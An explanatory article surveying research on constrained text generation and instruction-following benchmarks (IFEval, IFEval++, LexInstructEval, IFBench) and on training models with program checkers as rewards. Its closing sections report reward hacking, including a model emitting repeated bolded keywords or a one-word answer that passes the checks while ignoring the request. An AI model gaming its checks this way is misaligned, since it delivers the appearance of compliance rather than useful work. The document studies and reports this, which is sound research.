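However, broken length rules can't explain the whole drop. Even when the task had no length rule, BLEU was about ten points lower with REI than with plain English (28.64 against 38.89), although GPT-3.5 included almost 99% of the required words either way. Something about the markup or its examples led GPT-3.5 to write sentences less like the references. The study has no human ratings, so it is hard to say whether those sentences were worse. The drop was specific to this dataset. For headlines and for story middles of a fixed length, overlap was slightly higher with REI than with plain English.

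The prompts also included information from the reference text. The dataset, CommonGen, normally supplies a set of basic words and leaves their order and endings to the model. REI can't express such a request, so Zheng and colleagues took the order and exact forms from the reference text, along with the required length. A model given "customer", "paid" and "invoice" in that order already has three matching words and their arrangement. The plain-English prompts included the same information, so the comparison between the two prompts is fair. Comparing the results with those of earlier systems is unfair, however. NeuroLogic, a constrained decoding method from 2021, scored 28.10 on BLEU without being given the order, so FLAN-T5's 36.78 doesn't show that it writes better sentences.

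Some outputs have problems that both the checker and the overlap scores can miss. In one test, a story began with Jim lacking confidence in his home repair skills and ended with Jim excited to learn a new skill. The models had to write a middle sentence of nine words that included "attended". GPT-3.5 wrote "Jim attended a home repair workshop to gain confidence." FLAN-T5 wrote "Jim bought new gloves and attended a home repair." Both sentences meet the requirements, but people don't normally attend a home repair. In another test, GPT-3.5 met an eleven-word requirement with "A traditional dance is performed on the stage, wearing colorful costumes", which doesn't say who is wearing the costumes.

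In a harder test, the models received the first three sentences of a story and two possible endings, and had to write the missing fourth sentence and choose the right ending. Either ending satisfied the expression, so checking compliance didn't show whether the choice was correct. REI made almost no difference to this choice, which depended on understanding the story. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 88.99% of the time with plain English and 88.72% with REI. FLAN-T5 reached 84.61% by writing a fourth sentence for each ending and then comparing the two completed stories.

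### Other experiments from 2023

Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023) found the same weakness at counting in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*. They asked models to complete a sentence with an exact number of further words, from two to ten, and to end on a given word. ChatGPT got the count right 41% of the time, the last word 74% and both 36%. A fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, got both right 60% of the time. Adding three worked examples with explanations lowered ChatGPT's success at counting to 37%, apparently because it copied the lengths of the examples. The REI examples may have worked better because they showed a count inside the sentence, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

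Fine-tuning also works without special notation. In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model, InstructCTG, on constraints written in ordinary English, with a million examples for each of five kinds of constraint. It included the required keywords 97.5% of the time and always kept to the required length, though the length rule was easier than REI's because it allowed a range of about five words instead of an exact number. A version never trained on lengths still met 82% of the length constraints, and 88% with five examples in the prompt, compared with 65% for the original model. Zheng and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on plain English, so their results don't show that FLAN-T5 needed REI's tags, and the InstructCTG results suggest it might have done well without them.

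### Exact lengths since 2023

Later work supports the idea that visible counting did most of the work in REI. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, explained a countdown to the model in plain English and gave it a short example. For a three-word text, the model would write:

```
<3>Invoice <2>paid <1>yesterday. <0>
```

A program then removes the markers. Counting down has an advantage over REI's counting up, because the model always stops at zero and doesn't have to look back at the target.

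Xie and Lee asked models for English texts of an exact length, with targets from 1 to 1,000 words and one try for each. GPT-4.1 hit the target 1.9% of the time when the prompt only stated the length, and 94.2% of the time with a visible countdown. DeepSeek-V3 went from 0.7% to 86.8%, and the small open model Qwen3-8B from 0.6% to 72.1%. The prompts used no masks or other regex-like notation, so a visible countdown is enough to produce gains as large as REI's.

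*From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) uses an external tool to count the words and insert markers while the model writes. The model therefore doesn't have to count, but the method requires control over the generation process, which a prompt alone does not give.

Reasoning models can count reasonably well without markers. In Xie and Lee's first test, OpenAI's o4-mini hit the exact length 41.6% of the time from a plain instruction. The countdown raised this only to 51.2% and increased the average error from 4% of the requested length to 48%. With the countdown, the model sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers. Xie and Lee suspect that it interpreted the countdown as a request to reveal its private reasoning.

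Required words remain easy for language models to include, as they were for GPT-3.5 in 2023. The 15 models that Vasileva tested in 2026 included a required word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint. They were less reliable at following rules that apply throughout a response, such as limits on the length of every word, and their success on those rules fell faster as she added constraints.

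The countdown can also make the writing worse. On a set of varied requests with exact lengths, it raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 9.7% to 74.9% but lowered a model judge's score for its answers from 4.84 to 4.06 out of 10. (The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 95% for this test, but its results table doesn't support this.) In news summaries, overlap with the reference barely changed for GPT-4.1 but fell by about a quarter for Qwen3-8B. When Xie and Lee had GPT-4.1 write a free draft first and then rewrite it with the countdown in the same response, its score rose to 5.33, above the 4.84 it got with the plain instruction, and it hit the exact length 66.9% of the time.

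## Constraints in plain words, checked by program

People usually give language models formal requirements in plain words, such as "at least 400 words" or "don't use any commas", rather than as masks or countdown markers. A program can check compliance with many of these requests, and the standard benchmark for them is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Leading models now pass nearly all of it. But scores are much lower on two benchmarks from late 2025 with similar constraints: IFEval++, which tests each model on ten versions of every prompt, and LexInstructEval, which nests its rules inside one another.

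### What IFEval checks

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with a task and at least one constraint. The constraints come in 25 types:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a certain word at least twice |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in Korean |
| Length | 4 | Write fewer than seven sentences |
| Required elements | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Format | 6 | Put the whole answer in JSON |
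| Combination | 2 | Give two different answers, separated by six asterisks |
| Letter case | 3 | Use only capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

A regex could express many of these rules. For example, "Use no commas" is `^[^,]*$`, where the caret inside the brackets means "any character except". The language rule is harder to check exactly, because a program can only guess a text's language from its letters and words, so its yes or no is sometimes wrong.

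One of the prompts asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Its checker has these settings:

```
{"relation": "at least", "num_words": 400}
```

The checker counts the words in the response and compares the total with 400. It doesn't check the subject, so the word "sleep" repeated 400 times would pass. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more extreme case, in which the prompt asks for a story from a man's perspective but any single letter passes the check.

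To build the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each task. Random combinations can conflict, as when one constraint requires five paragraphs and another requires fewer than 20 words. They used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts and to reword the rest, so that a model couldn't do well just by handling one phrasing. Then they checked and edited every prompt by hand, though some conflicts remained.

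### Four scores from the same responses

IFEval reports strict and loose accuracy, each per prompt and per constraint. Suppose a prompt asks for an email of at least 300 words that has no commas and ends with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model writes 320 words without commas but puts the P.S. in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text break the exact match, so under strict scoring the response meets two of the three constraints and fails the prompt. Loose scoring removes the asterisks, so the response meets all three constraints and passes the prompt.

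Loose scoring can pass a prompt with several constraints even when no single version of the response satisfies all of them, because each constraint can pass on a different version. Suppose a letter must have at least 300 words and sit entirely inside quotation marks. A model writes "Sure, here is your letter:" on one line, followed by a 297-word letter in quotation marks. The full response has 302 words but doesn't start with a quotation mark. Without its first line, it starts correctly but is three words short. Loose scoring accepts the length of the full response and the quotation marks of the edited one, so the prompt passes.

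Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the small version of Google's PaLM 2 in 2023:

| Model | Prompts, strict | Prompts, loose | Constraints, strict | Constraints, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

GPT-4's four IFEval scores span more than eight points, so "GPT-4 scored 80% on IFEval" is ambiguous. Some evaluation software adds a fifth score. *IFEval*, a documentation page for the test collection Inspect Evals, defines the final score as the plain average of the four, which would be 81.3% for GPT-4.

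### Saturation

Dong, Zhang and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) that GPT-5 satisfied every constraint in 95.9% of the prompts (519 of 541) under strict scoring. They had first repaired some faulty prompts.

Newer models haven't scored much higher. *OpenCompass* (2026) lists 93.90% for Kimi-K2.5, 93.16% for GLM-5 and 92.79% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compared with 94.64% for GPT-5. Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview differ by only six prompts. The standard error at this level is about 1.1 percentage points, so the order of these models means little.

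The benchmark also no longer separates strong models from weak ones. The small model GPT-5-nano scores 90.20% on IFEval, less than three points below Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but trails it by 24 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (67.80% against 91.54%). The gap may be smaller on IFEval because following simple constraints takes much less ability than answering science questions. Even so, a model that does well on 25 familiar types of constraint may not do well on others, so the later benchmark IFBench uses 58 new types.

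### Ten versions of each prompt

A model that has learned to keep to a word limit should do about equally well whether the limit is 600 or 610. Dong and colleagues tested this with 48 IFEval prompts that had a word limit. They varied the wording between "at least", "at most" and "around", and the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, which gave 10,944 prompts in all. Qwen3-8B's success rate varied erratically as the number changed. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many prompts fail, even though every response that satisfies the tighter limit also satisfies the looser one. "Around" was the hardest of the three wordings. The larger Qwen3-32B was also unstable.

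They then built IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of the 541 original prompts. A language model wrote the variants, three of each kind:

- A reworded variant asks for the same thing in different words.
- A variant with a distractor adds another request. The blog post about sleep, for example, must also have a blank line between paragraphs. The checker still tests only the original constraint.
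- A reconfigured variant changes the constraint and the checker's settings together, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. If the constraint has nothing to adjust, as with JSON, the variant gives the model a different task with the same constraint.

The score for a group of k related prompts, reliable@k, is 1 if the responses to all k prompts pass and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over the groups. If a model passes nine of the ten blog-post prompts, its reliable@10 for that group is 0. At k = 1, with only the original prompt, the measure equals ordinary accuracy.

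GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop of the 46 models, 18.3%, from 95.9% on the original prompts to a reliable@10 of 78.4%. Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model in the study, fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Any measure that demands ten successes will be lower than one that demands a single success, so these drops don't by themselves show that small changes confuse models. A fairer baseline is pass^k on the original prompt. Dong and colleagues measured both for four models:

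| Model | Original prompt once | Original prompt ten times (pass^10) | Ten different versions (reliable@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Every model scored 12 to 18 points lower on ten different versions than on ten repeats. The comparison isn't exact, because the repeated runs drew tokens at random (otherwise the ten responses would have been nearly identical), while in the other two columns the model always chose its most likely next token. If anything, this makes the measured gap too small, since random sampling added a source of failure only to the repeats.

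Still, failures cluster in certain groups of prompts, much as they did in certain audit tasks. If Llama-3.3-70B had a 92.1% chance of passing each version independently, it would pass all ten only 44% of the time, rather than the observed 71%.

Rewording mattered least. Dong and colleagues also calculated reliable@4 for each kind of variant, covering the original prompt and its three variants of that kind. GPT-5 scored 90.4% with rewordings, 88.7% with changed constraints or tasks, and 86.5% with distractors. Changed constraints or tasks and distractors can also make a prompt harder, so a drop on them is weaker evidence of inconsistency.

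Accuracy on the original prompts doesn't fully predict reliability. Gemma 3 27B, for example, ranked 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval but 7th on reliable@10. Testing on the variants could therefore help developers choose between models with similar IFEval scores, though it requires ten times as many responses.

### Which constraints break

The drop varied a lot between types of constraint. The following figures compare the average success rate with the share of groups in which all ten responses passed. The last two columns are averages over six models, including GPT-5:

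| Constraint | GPT-5, average | GPT-5, all ten | Six models, average | Six models, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title in angle brackets | 99.5% | 97.3% | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| No commas | 99.3% | 92.9% | 97.9% | 86.6% |
| Number of words | 96.0% | 88.0% | 89.7% | 63.3% |
| Frequency of a letter | 97.0% | 87.9% | 74.2% | 49.5% |
| JSON | 88.8% | 52.9% | 92.5% | 56.8% |
| All capital letters | 80.4% | 44.0% | 79.7% | 38.7% |

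Titles are easy because the model has to produce one only once. Counting is harder, as it was for models given length rules in 2023. GPT-5 has largely overcome this difficulty, but Qwen3-32B's score fell from 83.1% to 40.0% on word counts.

The bottom two rows are odd because GPT-5 counts words and letters well but did much worse at writing in capitals. Dong and colleagues suspect that models don't learn which tokens contain lowercase letters. The checker may also be part of the problem. It also tests whether the text is in English, and a language detector that misidentifies text in capitals would reject correct responses.

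The JSON result is suspicious for another reason. The percentages correspond to 17 groups, and each of the six models passed between 9 and 11 of them. Models that differ so much elsewhere are unlikely to be equally bad at JSON. Some of these prompts, or the way the program checks them, probably cause failures in every model.

### Making models more reliable

Dong and colleagues tried several remedies, and the most effective was rejection sampling. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and a program checks them. A group of ten prompts counts as a success if each prompt has at least one response that passes. With three responses per prompt, the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B did with one. The gains levelled off at around 12 responses.

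Like any retry loop, this improves only what the program checks, and the program has to encode the constraint. Dong and colleagues assumed in their experiment that such a program was available, but an ordinary user's request arrives as plain text. They suggest having a language model extract the rules from the request, though it could extract them incorrectly.

Other remedies gave smaller or less consistent gains. More reasoning before the answer usually helped, especially with GPT-5-mini, but made Qwen3-32B worse. A system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) encouraging the model to follow instructions better did not help, and some prompts that gave the model a persona lowered its reliability by up to 8.2%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on other variants of the IFEval prompts raised its reliable@10 from 34.8% to more than 45%. The researchers removed only exact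 copies of the test prompts from the training set, so some of the improvement may come from practice on nearly identical tasks.

A model's stated confidence is almost useless for predicting which prompts it will fail. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence before answering, then measured how often a prompt it went on to follow had a higher rating than one it failed. The result was 0.549, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations reached 0.757, which is better but still far from dependable.

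### Rules inside other rules

IFEval's constraints mostly apply to the whole response. *LexInstructEval* (2025) tests constraints on particular parts of the response, such as the last word of the third sentence. It defines each rule in a small formal grammar, then uses templates to turn the rule into ordinary English or Chinese for the model.

A rule has three parts, called the procedure, the relation and the value. The procedure leads to a piece of the text through a series of steps. Each step names a unit and an operation. The units run from the whole answer through paragraphs, lines, list items, sentences and words down to single letters and punctuation marks. A regex can define a further unit, which the grammar calls a pattern. There are five operations:

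| Symbol | Operation |
|---|---|
| `@N` | Take unit number N (`@-1` is the last, and `@` alone means every one) |
| `!N` | Take everything before unit N |
| `$N` | Take everything after unit N |
| `%` | Take the text between neighbouring units |
| `#` | Count the units |

The relation and the value then state what must be true of the result. Suppose the last sentence of the second paragraph must contain exactly two invoice codes. The rule is:

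```
procedure: paragraph @2, sentence @-1,
           pattern INV-[0-9]{4} #
relation:  =
value:     2
```

A model gets the request in words and writes:

```
Thank you for your letter.

Two invoices are open. Please pay INV-0427 and INV-0431.
```

The checker works through the procedure from the outside in:

1. It splits the response at the blank line and keeps the second paragraph, which starts with "Two invoices".
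2. It splits that paragraph into sentences and keeps the last one, "Please pay INV-0427 and INV-0431."
3. It counts the matches for the pattern in that sentence and gets 2.
4. It compares 2 with the required value and accepts the response.

If the procedure had used `@` to select every paragraph, one paragraph that broke the rule would have been enough to reject the response.

The grammar excludes combinations that make no sense. Numerical relations such as "more than" apply only to counts, so no rule can require a sentence to be greater than 5. Relations such as "starts with" apply only to text.

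Nesting makes a rule fragile, because a mistake in an early step affects every later step. If the model had started with "Sure, here is the letter:" and a blank line, the letter itself would have read the same, but "Thank you for your letter." would have become the second paragraph, and the checker would have found no invoice codes in that paragraph's last sentence. If the model had put a single line break between its two paragraphs, the letter would also have read the same, but the checker would have counted only one paragraph, because it splits at blank lines.

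### Scores on nested rules

LexInstructEval has 2,475 instructions, about half in English and half in Chinese. Another language model screened them for awkward or contradictory wording, and then human annotators reviewed them. The benchmark grades 1,078 as hard, based on how deep the procedure goes, which operations and relations it uses, how complex the value is, and how many constraints the instruction contains.

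The study tested 31 models four times each. These are the average scores for seven of them:

| Model | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.2% | 74.2% |
| o4-mini | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 30.8% |

Scores on the hard items in LexInstructEval are much lower than scores on IFEval. The OpenCompass list gives IFEval scores of 88.17% for GPT-4.1 and 90.02% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the hard LexInstructEval items, even o3 scored only 49.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4 scored below 20%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 would presumably do much better.

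OpenAI's four reasoning models scored between 64.6% and 70.2%, and no other model scored above 51%. A model that can plan and check a draft before answering would plausibly be better at rules like these. *LexInstructEval* concludes that reasoning models consistently beat the others, but in its own results, three Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored slightly below ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. At 32 billion parameters, the model trained to imitate R1 scored 24.2% and the ordinary one scored 25.5%.

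The study also reports that o3 did much better in Chinese (76.9%) than in English (63.5%). The two halves of the benchmark are separate sets of questions rather than translations of each other, so the English half may be harder, and the gap need not mean that o3 is better at following Chinese instructions.

### Depth or number

In detailed results for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, adding a level to a procedure usually lowered accuracy more than adding another shallow instruction did. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell sharply as soon as the rules became deeper, while o3 remained fairly accurate with several deep rules at once.

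This comparison is hard to interpret because one more level and one more instruction don't add equal difficulty. Each extra level also adds another place where the model and the checker may divide the text differently. For example, a model might count a heading as its own paragraph, or its sentence count might differ from the checker's because only one of them treats "Dr." as the end of a sentence. Some of the apparent effect of depth could therefore come from these differences.

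Models also comply less often when prompts contain more constraints. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,200 prompts with program-checked constraints. Average accuracy was 80.82% for prompts with one or two constraints of a single type and 36.76% for prompts with four to eight constraints of four types. Compounding would produce most of that drop. If the easier prompts average 1.5 constraints and the harder ones six, a model that meets each constraint independently at the rate implied by 80.82% would pass about 43% of the harder prompts.

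Compliance also depended on how the prompt presented its constraints. GPT-4o passed 70.5% of the prompts when they included worked examples with constraints of the same type, 62.5% when they listed the constraints point by point, and 59.0% when they included the constraints in the sentences of the request, as most people do. The models in this study are now old (the GPT models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o), and the size of the effect may have changed.

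### Errors in the checkers

A program returns the same result every time it checks the same response, but that result can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few of their constraints are completely verifiable. To check "around 450 words," for example, the program has to turn "around" into a range of numbers that the model isn't given.

Dong and colleagues list 49 IFEval prompts they revised, or 9% of the benchmark. Most of the faults are minor. In 29 cases, the prompt asked for all capitals or all lowercase but didn't say the response had to be in English, which the checker required. A model would normally have answered an English prompt in English anyway. In four more, the prompt asked for two responses but didn't say they had to be different, which the checker also required.

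Other faults make a correct answer fail. One prompt asked for at least five sections, but its checker accepted only exactly five. Another asked for the letter o at least six times, but its checker required fewer than six. Six prompts were impossible to satisfy. One told the model to repeat the request word for word, including its commas, and also to use no commas. In a seventh case the code was at fault, because the prompt asked for at least four hashtags and the checker could count only the letters a to z.

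The contradictory settings affect five prompts. Together with the six impossible prompts, they could lower a perfectly compliant model's score by up to two percentage points. That was negligible when GPT-4 failed 125 prompts, but GPT-5 failed only 22 on the repaired version, and eleven more failures would raise that total by half. A score of 99% on the original benchmark would be suspicious, because the model would have to pass prompts that it would fail if it followed the instructions as written.

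A language model wrote all of the nearly 4,900 IFEval++ variants, so some may contain errors. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5-mini screen each variant, with the checker's code in its prompt. In a test on 3,000 deliberately broken cases, it caught 2,997, though accidental mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones. The researchers argue that most of the groups must be valid because GPT-5 scored 78.4%. That is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining 21.6% is due to failures by GPT-5 and how much to faulty prompts or checkers.

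LexInstructEval's checker agreed with human experts on 97% of 500 sampled cases, far better than GPT-4o did as a judge of multiple instructions in the experiment by Harada and colleagues. But the checker's 3% error rate is about the same size as the gap between o3 and o4-mini, so the order of those two models could depend on its mistakes if they affect the models differently. The overall rate also doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in the deeply nested rules, where splitting the text wrongly does the most damage.

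Program checks can be too strict or too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that mathematics checkers that compare a final answer with a reference answer mostly err by being too strict. At least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average, often because of notation or formatting. Checkers for plain-language constraints can be too strict in the same way, as with the bold cake sentence, but they are also too lenient about everything the constraint leaves out, such as whether the blog post is about sleep. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark that covers 17 models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, combines program checks with a model judge, which can assess requirements that code can't but reintroduces the errors that program checks were supposed to avoid.

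Researchers can find many checker errors by comparing verdicts with human labels before they publish scores. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), a study of prompts with up to 20 instructions, did this for 19 of its checkers, using labels from people who hadn't seen the program's verdicts. One checker was counting the opening line of a code fence as a short title, so the researchers fixed it and rescored the responses. After that, 18 of the 19 checkers matched the human labels exactly. The other, which looked for at least two named sources, wrongly rejected three of 15 responses. Each checker was tested on only 15 to 31 responses, so one that matched all 15 of its labels could still be wrong up to 18% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

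## Training models to satisfy checkable constraints

High IFEval scores may partly reflect practice, because some developers train their models on the same types of constraint. For example, Nvidia combined instructions with constraints from IFEval's list to produce training data for its 2024 model Nemotron-4 340B. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built IFBench to test whether skill on IFEval carries over to unfamiliar constraints. They also trained models using programs that check constraints, which greatly improved compliance but made the answers worse in other ways.

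### The gap between IFEval and IFBench

IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint that aren't in IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues collected some of the constraints from users and wrote the others themselves. They attached most of them to unpublished requests that people had made to a chatbot, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. Here are four of the constraints:

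- Use only words whose lengths are prime numbers.
- Write two statements for every question.
- Nest brackets at least five levels deep.
- Start each sentence with the last word of the one before.

In 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench, while even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. That is plausible, but they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging, so the gap reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. For instance, alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables would be hard for most models even with training.

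Scores have risen a lot since then. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranked Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. The 0.4-point difference is about one prompt. IFBench's constraints are now public, so a high score is weaker evidence than in 2025 that a model can handle constraints it has never seen.

### Using the checker as a reward

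Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own answers, using a program to score them. Unlike the supervised fine-tuning of FLAN-T5, it needs no reference answers. For checkable constraints, it works like this:

1. The researchers take a request and append one or more constraints, avoiding combinations that contradict each other.
2. The model writes several answers to the prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues used 16.
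3. A program checks each answer against each constraint.
4. The program adds up the rewards for the constraints that the answer meets.
5. The training algorithm changes the model's weights to make answers with high rewards more likely and answers with low rewards less likely.

The reward for an answer to a prompt with n constraints is

Σ vᵢ · mᵢ · wᵢ,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n, vᵢ is the checker's result for constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that set how much the constraint counts.

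For the last step, Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt. In its standard form, it gives each answer a value by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the request is for a reminder about invoice INV-0427 that uses "overdue" at least twice, has no commas and is at most 40 words long. If each constraint is worth one point and four answers earn 3, 2, 2 and 1 points, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The first answer gets a value of about 1.4, the last gets about −1.4 and the other two get 0. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. If all four answers had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from them.

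The two-word answer "overdue overdue" would also earn all 3 points.

The training prompts combined requests from an existing dataset with constraints from IFEval and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new constraint types that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for training. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. Training for 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

### How much compliance improved

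The main experiment used Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pyatkin and colleagues say in their introduction that training raised its score from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench. Their results tables, however, list its final IFBench score as 44.6%, and show 45.9% as the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after the same kind of training.

The starting scores of 82.4% and 28.9% also belong to the finished Tülu 3, but the new training started from an earlier version that scored 81.1% and 25.5% (25.2% in one table). From that version, the gain on IFBench was about 19 points. The standard error of a score near 45% on 300 prompts is about 2.9 points, so none of these discrepancies changes the overall result.

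The gains varied between kinds of constraint:

| IFBench constraints | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Repeat no word more than a set number of times | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| Format | Put each word on a new line | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| Sentences | Make each sentence a set number of words longer than the last | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| Counts | Include exactly five numbers | 45.3% | 53.1% |

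Models scored even higher when the researchers started from base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and had them reason before answering. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, reached 54.1% on IFBench, and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B 53.7%. The improvement may be due more to the reasoning than to the starting point. These models did poorly on other tasks. The Qwen model solved only 15.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which Pyatkin and colleagues attribute to its lack of general instruction tuning.

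### What helped with new constraints

Models followed constraints better on IFEval and IFBench when their training prompts had up to five or six constraints rather than fewer, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Training prompts with several constraints may be more informative because partly correct answers earn different rewards.

The range of numbers in the training constraints also mattered. A model trained on limits outside IFEval's range, such as 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, did worse on IFEval than a model trained on the test's range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test's did as well as the one trained on the test's range, and often better. Models don't automatically apply a rule learned for one number to another, which fits the erratic results that Dong and colleagues found when they changed the word limits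 in IFEval prompts.

Removing the entire length or keyword category from the training constraints lowered IFEval scores the most, while removing the letter case or format category hardly changed them. Adding IFEval's own constraints to IFTrain raised IFEval scores but made less difference to IFBench scores.

### Comparison with preference training

A checker can also supply data for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, without a separate reward during training. Pyatkin and colleagues collected answers from five other models and paired answers that met every constraint with answers that broke at least one. They then trained Tülu 3 on the same prompts with DPO or with GRPO:

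| Starting version | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | DPO | 76.89% | 25.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | 85.77% | 28.6% |
| After earlier preference training | DPO | 79.67% | 29.3% |
| After earlier preference training | GRPO | 89.65% | 30.6% |

GRPO was clearly better on IFEval. On IFBench, it led by only 3.4 points in one comparison and 1.3 in the other, and each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

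GRPO's 30.6% is also far below the 44.6% it reached from the same starting version in the main experiment. The choice of prompts may partly explain the gap. To build the pairs, the researchers kept only prompts for which another model had already met every constraint, and these were mostly easy. Of the cases the models got completely right, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five. RLVR can normally use hard prompts without first finding a correct answer to each, and this restriction removed that advantage.

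Better preference pairs narrow the gap between DPO and RLVR somewhat. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered one constraint at a time and paired answers that satisfied different versions of the instruction. DPO on 12,000 of their training examples raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFBench score from 26.5% to 34.9% at best. Pyatkin and colleagues raised the same model's score from 31.3% to 45.9% with RLVR. RLVR's gain was larger (about 15 points against 8), but it probably used more training data. The different starting scores also suggest that the two teams tested the model somewhat differently.

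### Answers written for the checker

Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers from before and after RLVR. They removed the constraints from the prompts they gave it, so that it would rate how well each answer dealt with the request itself. It rated the answers from after RLVR lower on both IFEval and IFBench.

Tülu's score also fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to general requests with a reference model's. Its scores for mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so it seems to have kept most of its abilities but become worse at giving helpful answers.

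One training prompt shows how far this can go. It asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize its profit. The answer also had to have at least 972 words, highlight at least six sections, use "interview" at least five times and include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". A model trained too heavily on the constraints wrote these words in bold over and over:

```
**Call** **implement** **physical** **shoulder**
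**interview** **interview** **call** **implement** ...
```

If this text continues long enough, it meets every constraint, but it never mentions flowers or prices. Exploiting a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage is called reward hacking.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. A recipe for tiramisu that never repeats a word will be worse than an ordinary recipe, and a judge that doesn't know about the rule will mark it down. But the constraints themselves can't explain the whole loss. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) repeated the training in five set-ups, using Tülu 3 and two small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Ratings fell by 1.26 points even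 on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training.

For example, one prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of code, with no word used more than five times. The original model gave a short, clear explanation that followed the rule and scored 7 out of 10. After training, the model answered only "config", which also followed the rule but scored 1.

Shorter answers make many constraints easier to meet. In a *LIFT* experiment, the median answer from Qwen2.5-7B shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps of training on IFTrain, and to 18 after 390. At step 180, the model's IFBench score had risen from 27.0% to 43.0%, but its scores on two broader tests of instruction following, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, had fallen slightly.

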